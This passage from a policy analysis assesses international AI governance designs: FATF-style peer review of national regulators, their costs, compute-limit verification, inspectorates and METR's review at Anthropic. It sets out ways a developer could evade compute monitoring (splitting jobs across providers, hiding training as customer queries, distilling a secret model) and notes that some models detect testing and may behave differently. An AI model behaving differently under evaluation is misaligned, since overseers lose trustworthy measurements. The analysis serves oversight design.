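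The IAIO would then review Canada itself. It would examine whether Canadian law matches the standard and whether the regulator can enforce it, probably with a list of outcomes like the FATF's 11. If it copied the FATF's procedure, Canada would submit a self-report, officials from other members would interview the regulator and read some of its licence files, and the membership would decide the grade. Belgium's FATF evaluation took more than 17 months, and leading developers release new models every few months. Any model the reviewers looked at would be out of date before they published, so they would have to judge the regulator's methods.

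Certified states would ban imports from uncertified states if the goods were made with AI, and could stop selling those states advanced chips. A state would have to adopt these bans to be certified itself, so the penalties would apply unless governments agreed to waive them. Usually, governments have to agree before they punish a state. But Trager and colleagues warn that if one or two large markets left, others might follow until little of the arrangement remained.

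Licences also do little about models that anyone can download. Luke Budka, an AI director at a marketing agency, told Verdict that people already run hundreds of thousands of language models on personal computers. A regulator can't recall those models, though it can refuse permission to publish new ones.

### What exists now

International bodies already do some of the scientific work. More than 100 experts, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The British government commissioned it, and an advisory panel with members from more than 30 countries and international organisations supports it, according to the report team's 2026 press release. The report lists nine secretariat staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and others at Mila, a Quebec research institute. As with the IPCC, most of the labour comes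 from outside the secretariat, but here one government provides much of the secretariat itself.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The UN's technology office, its telecommunication agency and UNESCO supply the secretariat's staff, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office, and plans a full one for 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

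The network of government AI institutes still has ten members. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Neither the network nor the two scientific groups seem to publish a separate budget.

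Members of the network have run three joint tests:

| Date | What they tested | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model, on two testing platforms | Lessons about how differences in method change the results |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English |
| July 2025 | AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Mainly lessons about how to test agents |

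The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, said the findings from its first test concerned the testing method, not the model. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the language test, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). UK AISI's list of participants in the third test does not include the United States. These tests show that national institutes can work on the same problem without a large secretariat, but not that they would publish an unwelcome finding about a member's leading company. In its own account of the network, the American institute promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" there (NIST (2026)).

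### Are there regulators to review?

A peer review of regulators needs regulators with legal powers, enough staff and access to developers. The four most important governments differ a good deal on these points.

| | Legal powers | Staff and money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | Can demand information, test models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover | More than 125 staff, many of whom work on other things, such as promoting AI | Developers must report models above $10^{25}$ operations; the office can demand access |
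| China: Cyberspace Administration | Can require a security assessment before a public launch | No published figure for AI | Tests services before launch, largely for banned content |
| UK: AI Security Institute | None of its own when it was set up | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year | By agreement with developers |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None of its own when it was set up | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | By agreement with developers |

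The EU comes closest to what Trager and colleagues had in mind. The duties it places on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, as *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes, and its power to fine them took effect a year later. Little is known yet about how it uses that power. China's regulator has authority over companies under 2023 rules, but those rules do not cover models that companies build without offering them to the Chinese public. Britain probably has the most experienced government testers, but they depend on companies' goodwill.

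The United States has most of the leading developers but the weakest regulatory powers. The agreement that American executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 relies mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so reviewers would have to grade a mixture of state and federal rules. The United States would fail its first review by the IAIO's standard, which gives it a reason not to join.

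### Is there a capital ratio for AI?

Banking supervisors can compare countries because they agree on what a capital ratio is, even if banks calculate it differently. The closest equivalent in AI is the amount of computation used in training, but this is more like a bank's size than its capital. A regulator can use it to decide which developers to watch, but not to judge how well they control the risks.

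Test scores say more, but they depend heavily on how the tester works. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of five. If the tester lets it try ten times and counts any success, the score rises from 20% to 89%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Both figures are correct. The model would pass or fail a standard of "no more than 50%" depending on the number of attempts. Testers can also get better results by giving a model more computing time or better tools. Some models detect that they are being tested and may behave differently.

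The network's first guidance, completed in July 2026, addresses such problems. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and getting a model to show what it can do, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It does not set a pass mark. The Canadian institute also argues that testers should be as open as possible while withholding details that would help someone misuse a model, such as test questions about biological weapons. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating some of the most important tests.

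The FSB published 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI, but said they were not an international standard and did not directly address the risks of frontier models (FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector*).

For now, an AI body could set procedural standards. It could ask whether national law requires developers to test models before release, report incidents and protect their systems against theft, and whether the regulator can punish them if they don't. Technical experts might agree on this faster than their governments would on anything broader. A survey of proposed institutions by the Institute for Law & AI cites research finding that American and Chinese specialists readily work together on technical AI standards, but that their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

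### Would a bad rating cost anything?

SCSP expects investors and businesses to avoid a country with a bad rating, and points to Pakistan's experience on the FATF's grey list. But any harm from grey-listing comes largely from small countries' dependence on foreign banks. In AI, the countries imposing a penalty would mostly depend on the countries they were penalizing. Two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading systems (The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026)). If Europe banned American models because the United States was uncertified, European companies would lose some of their best tools. Europe could hardly threaten to cut off the supply of chips either, because American companies design them.

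Import bans would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can identify an aircraft from an uncertified country, but a car or a piece of accounting software shows little trace of the model that helped design it. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software need further development.

The penalty would work better against a small state that attracted developers by offering weak rules. Such a state would need foreign chips and customers, and the large markets could easily do without it. This would make the penalty worth having, since one such haven could undermine every other country's licences. Milder measures might be more realistic against the two leading countries. Governments could refuse to buy uncertified AI, and insurers might charge more to cover it. Nobody has tried either on an international scale.

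### Which host could serve?

The OECD looks like the best host for a body that reviews regulators. It already houses the FATF and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that discusses AI policy. It also collects reports from companies under the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary code for AI developers. The Responsible AI Institute has suggested modelling that process on the FATF, with regional organisations that would adapt the standards. An OECD host need not exclude China, which is a member of the FATF.

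The BIS could pay more reliably than any government, but it exists to serve central banks, which have little to do with most AI risks. Financial risks are better left to the FSB, which is already working on them. In April 2026 it was collecting information from its members about Anthropic's Mythos model because of fears about cyberattacks (Claims Journal (2026)). In August its chair warned finance ministers about frontier models and asked authorities to support their safe release (Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*).

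The UN would suit a scientific panel because it would give poorer countries a say, but the American vote in February suggests that the US government would oppose a UN body with more power. UK AISI could expand the network's coordinating team within months, but it would be a poor permanent host because it would also employ some of the officials under review.

### A costed sketch

The sketch assumes 20 member jurisdictions, each reviewed every two years, or ten reviews a year. For the secretariat, the low estimate uses the FATF's cost per person (about €0.2 million) and the high estimate uses the FSB's (about €0.4 million). For national specialists, the low estimate uses €3,500 a week, the top rate for officials used earlier. The high estimate doubles that rate because AI companies compete for the same people. A working year has 45 weeks. The numbers of people, the weeks and the computing costs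 are guesses.

| Yearly cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 40 staff: €8.0m | 80 staff: €32.0m |
| Host's unpaid offices and services | None (included above) | €34,000 per member of staff: €2.7m |
| Reviewers' time | 6 people for 8 weeks per review: €1.7m | 10 people for 20 weeks per review: €14.0m |
| Reviewers' travel | €8,000 each: €0.5m | €15,000 each: €1.5m |
| Reviewed states' work, including follow-up | 3.5 person-years per review: €5.5m | 14 person-years per review: €44.1m |
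| National specialists for standards and joint tests | 30 full-time: €4.7m | 120 full-time: €37.8m |
| Computing power for joint tests | €1.0m | €10.0m |
| **Total** | **€21.4m** | **€142.1m** |

The secretariat's budget would be only €8 million to €32 million of this. The total is between a tenth and a half of what IAEA safeguards cost once national work is counted. Annual reviews would raise the total to between €29 million and €202 million, and the high estimate would be about two-thirds of the IAEA figure.

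The sum leaves out the national regulators, which governments would need under any system and which would probably cost more than everything in the table. If each of the 20 members spent between a tenth and a half of what Britain spends on its institute, the total would be about €150 million to €760 million a year, at €1.15 to the pound. Smaller states could save money by using the service that Trager and colleagues suggest, in which the international body monitors companies at a government's request. That would turn part of the secretariat into a small inspectorate, and the secretariat would need a larger budget.

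A scientific report alone would be far cheaper. With 10 to 20 secretariat staff and 100 authors giving 10% to 20% of their time, it would cost €4 million to €14 million a year at the same rates.

### Which findings would be credible?

A yearly scientific report based on evidence that developers and researchers publish could be credible from the start. It would be weaker on unreleased models unless companies let its authors see what they know about those models.

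An AI body could produce credible comparisons of national laws within a few years. Its reviewers would need only an agreed text and the laws themselves, as in the Basel Committee's reviews, and €21 million a year might well be enough. Judging whether regulators enforce those laws would cost more, and the regulators would have to let foreign officials read licence files. With that kind of access, reviewers could reach a fair judgement of the EU's AI Office, but they would have much less to examine in a country where developers decide what to show the government.

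Joint tests could produce credible findings about a model if its developer gave several institutes the same access and the institutes published the results even when the results embarrassed a member. The findings would apply only to the version they tested.

A certificate would not be reliable evidence about military systems or about a model that a company trained in secret with its government's help. The IAIO plan excludes military AI, as do many existing laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied, and that governments often don't publish the rules for those uses. Reviewers can't check those rules against a standard unless they are allowed to read them.

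## What would be lost without inspectors, and how could the work be divided?

Suppose 20 states agree that nobody may train an AI model with more than $10^{25}$ operations. This limit is realistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and the four that set a firm limit put it between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$. One state certifies that all its developers have complied, but a company there has trained a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

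The company owns a data centre with 10,000 chips. At the chip speed used earlier ($10^{15}$ operations a second, of which training uses 40%), the run takes 87 days:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 7.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 87\ \text{days}$$

The national regulator believes the company's claim that it used only $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which would have taken 23 days, and that the chips spent the other 64 days answering customers' queries.

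### What a peer review would see

If an AI body reviewed each member every two years, the next review would begin, on average, about a year after the company's run broke the limit. If that review took as long as Belgium's FATF evaluation, the report would come out almost two and a half years after the run.

The licence files that the reviewers read would contain the company's own figures. A report from the data centre would not be an independent check, because the company owns the data centre. Existing regulators have the same problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU's AI law, Britain's voluntary system and a 2023 American order (since revoked) all relied on developers' own figures for computing, with no independent technical way to check them.

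A careful reviewer would ask how the regulator knew what the chips were doing for those 64 days. If the regulator had never checked electricity use or customers' bills, the reviewers could give it a low grade. That grade would be fair and useful, but it would not reveal that anyone had broken the limit. A regulator that knew about the violation and helped hide it might even get a better grade, because it would have made sure the file looked complete.

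The reviewers would have better evidence if the company had rented its chips. Cloud providers record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and Ansari considers these records usable now. Software has identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A customer can also divide a job among several providers, as money launderers split cash deposits to stay below the amount that banks must report. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, took $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations and could have appeared as 58 separate jobs of $10^{22}$ each.

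### What inspectors would see, and what they could miss

Inspectors with access to the data centre could count the chips, read the electricity meter and draw up a balance like the one the IAEA uses for uranium. Over the 87 days, the chips could have performed $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The company declared $8 \times 10^{24}$ for training. If its billing records showed that customers' queries took another $2 \times 10^{24}$, $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, twice the legal limit, would be unaccounted for.

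This balance is less reliable than the one for uranium. Computation leaves nothing behind to weigh, so the inspectors need power readings from the time of the run. Those readings show how heavily the chips were used but not what they were used for. The 40% is also uncertain. If the company's engineers got 50% out of the chips, they could have performed another $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, three quarters of the limit, with the same chips in the same time.

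The inspectors could also ask the company to repeat part of the declared training from saved copies of the model and check whether the results matched. This would show whether the declared run was real, but not whether it was the only run. For that reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats declared and undeclared computing as separate problems.

Inspectors who came every three months could start asking questions within weeks of the run's end. But a data centre with 100,000 chips would finish the same run in nine days, so the inspectors would need to leave meters and cameras there between visits. And if the company had also used an undeclared data centre, inspectors restricted to declared sites would miss it, as they did in Iraq.

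### Which methods are ready?

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. The table lists the ones that matter most for this case.

| Readiness in 2026 | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Visits to data centres; cloud providers' billing records; rough estimates of computing from power use |
| Needs engineering but no new science | A registry of chips; checking a chip's location by how fast it answers a signal; identity checks on cloud customers |
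| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters in chips; cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model; chips that can vouch for the work of a whole cluster |
| Only an idea | Training runs that cannot start until several governments have approved them cryptographically |

The counters would make the inspectors' balance much more exact. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that, until then, physical access to data centres can often substitute for the missing technology. If this is right, inspectors are more valuable now than they will be once the technology works.

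Governments might also want to limit research into better training methods, since these reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including automated reviews of code and sting operations. A country's own regulator would be hard to trust with a sting operation against a national champion.

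### What can outsiders see?

CFC-11 from the illegal factories in China drifted across the border. A training run emits no such gas, but it needs chips, a building and a lot of electricity. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten to show how a site's appearance changes with its size. It also shows how long the site would take to reach the limit at the speed assumed above.

| Chips | Power | From outside | Time to reach $10^{25}$ operations |
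|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 3 days |

Satellites can photograph a site without the state's permission. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, though four is a very small sample. Satellite images would probably show the company's data centre in this case, but not what its chips were computing. Electricity records might show a steady, heavy load, but an outsider would need the local utility's help to get them.

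Sales records cover more of the world. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of most of the rest. That would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and a secret site with 10,000 chips would need only 1% of them.

A released model is also weak evidence of whether a company kept within the training limit. Outsiders can test how capable the model is, but its capability may come more from clever methods than from a large training run. The company could also keep an illegal model to itself, use its outputs to train a smaller one within the limit, and release the smaller one. Examining the smaller model would not expose the violation, because the company's claims about that model would be true.

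The remaining source of information is the company's staff, since many engineers would know about an 87-day run on 10,000 chips. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A tip would be much more useful to an inspectorate, which could send someone to read the meter, than to the secretariat of a network body, which could only ask the state for an explanation.

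Afina and Lewis argue that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI because it is essentially software. This objection is strong against tracking finished models, which people can copy onto a disk, but weaker against checking large training runs, at least while these need big data centres. That may change, since start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents.

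### What METR learned at Anthropic

A reviewer can learn a lot from a developer that cooperates. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR for the work.

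METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. The company's combined index of test scores was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The index included models that Anthropic's employees were using but the public had never seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace, and that the internal models rule this out.

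METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote in a private version of that report that the pace had plausibly more than doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

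But Anthropic kept control of the evidence. It could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published text. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say where this mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement on evidence they cannot see.

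Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. That check was the part of the plan closest to what an inspector would need in the hidden-training case.

METR had less evidence in its September review of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) relied mainly on test scores from the company, a questionnaire and one interview, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

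Nothing suggests that Anthropic gave METR false data, and METR published conclusions that were awkward for the company. But Anthropic had invited the review and had broken no international rule. A company with an illegal model would have good reason to refuse the same requests. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access, whereas an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have that worry.

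The IAEA keeps most of what it learns about individual plants confidential, so having inspectors would not necessarily tell the public more. But a state under safeguards can't choose which accounting records the inspectors may see, and the agency's board can act on a finding even if the details stay secret.

### Can a review keep up?

METR published its assessment 85 days after starting work, while Belgium's FATF evaluation took more than 17 months. If Anthropic kept up the pace that METR estimated, in those 17 months it would make as much progress as it used to make in about 32. The computing power used for the largest training runs has been doubling about every six months. If that continued, the largest run would use about seven times as much by the end of a 17-month review.

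A network body could work faster by asking narrower questions, keeping a team on call and publishing without waiting for a plenary. States could also update their self-reports every three months. Speed would help most with new kinds of risk that the regulator has not yet noticed. It would do little for the hidden-training case, because the reviewers would still be relying on false figures.

### Dividing the work

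Most of what an AI body might do does not need inspectors.

| Function | Better design | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Network body | The authors mostly need published research, and their employers will pay them |
| Standards | Network body | National regulators have to write the standards into law and apply them |
| Review of national rules | Network body | Reviewers can compare the laws with an agreed text |
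| Incident reports | Network body, with a few permanent staff on call | National agencies hear of accidents first, and both sides gain from a warning |
| Help for weaker states | Network body, with long-term funding | Experienced regulators can train others, but short grants leave gaps |
| Model testing | Both | National institutes have the experts, but a state may protect its own leading company |
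| Checks on computing | Inspectorate | Somebody independent has to count chips and read meters, again and again |
| Challenge inspections (visits on suspicion, at short notice) | Inspectorate | They need a legal right of entry that does not depend on the suspect's goodwill |

Scientific assessment is less straightforward than the table suggests. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's literature review, cites researchers who warn that an IPCC for digital technology would face a harder task than the IPCC does, because companies hold much of the data. To assess unreleased models, a volunteer panel would need access like METR's and members who could keep what they saw confidential.

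The simplest way to divide model testing would be for national institutes to run most tests and a small international laboratory to repeat some of them. The repeat tests would matter most when a national institute had just cleared its own country's leading developer.

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors use national agencies

Each state keeps its own nuclear accounts, and the IAEA is supposed to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid duplicating its work. An AI inspectorate could likewise let national regulators issue licences and keep routine records, then check a sample of both.

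Argentina and Brazil combined the two designs even more closely in 1991. Their joint nuclear agency has a small staff and borrows most of its inspectors from national bodies. Inspectors from each country inspect the other's plants, and the IAEA also inspects both. The agency is close to a network body with a right of entry. It was easier to agree on than a similar body for AI would be, because both governments had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, whereas the United States and China are still competing to lead in AI.

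The Chemical Weapons Convention also has national authorities, which collect declarations from chemical companies, pass them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and accompany its inspectors on visits. Chemical companies worried about protecting their secrets, as AI developers do. Under "managed access", a state may cover sensitive equipment or limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns by other means. In a data centre, inspectors might check the chips and the power records without seeing the model.

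Any member of the convention may also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The state can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. That is long enough to delete files, though probably not to remove 10,000 chips unnoticed. No member has demanded such an inspection, perhaps because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. American law lets the president refuse one on grounds of national security. An AI treaty with the same exception would exclude some of the sites that other countries most wanted to inspect.

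### Could the inspectors come later?

Governments could start with a network body, which needs no treaty, and add inspectors later. The inspectors would need things to check against, such as an agreed limit, a definition of a single training run, and national records of chips and licences. A network body could produce these while engineers worked on the missing technology.

International inspection powers have grown in stages before. The IAEA started with small reactors around 1960, and full safeguards began to cover all the nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons only in the 1970s. In the European Union, national bank supervisors met in an advisory committee from 2004. Ten years later the European Central Bank took over supervision of the largest banks, using teams that mix its own staff with national supervisors. But that step followed a financial crisis and took place in a union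 with its own courts and binding law.

A cheap body might also make a stronger one less likely. Governments could point to it as proof that they had acted, and a state's certificate could reassure people about things nobody had checked. The Basel Committee is 52 years old and the FATF is 37, and neither has gained a right of entry.

The history of biological weapons is weaker evidence than it seems that a small body would displace an inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention until the United States rejected it in 2001. Members settled for regular meetings and a small support unit only after that, so this arrangement didn't cause the protocol's failure, though it may have made the failure easier to accept. An AI network body could displace an inspectorate only if governments would otherwise create one, and the US government has rejected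 international control of AI altogether. The founders could at least reduce the risk of false reassurance by having the body state, whenever it certifies a country's rules, that nobody has checked the country's computing.

Waiting to start a chip registry would also leave more chips untracked. A registry can follow new chips from the factory because so few companies make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Chips sold before the registry starts have to be found some other way, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden chips the hardest part of enforcing any limit. Ansari warns that manufacturing may not stay so concentrated. A network body could therefore start with the registry, using reports from manufacturers and customs agencies, without sending anyone into a data centre.

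A small inspectorate need not be very expensive either. If two inspectors spent three days at each of the 100 largest AI data centres four times a year, they would spend a combined 2,400 days in the field. At the IAEA's €15,000 to €21,000 per day, that comes to €36 million to €50 million a year. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, and inspecting them all on the same schedule would cost between €121 million and €668 million a year. Many of those do no AI training, so the cheaper programme might cover most of the declared computing that matters. Neither sum includes the cost of searching for undeclared sites.
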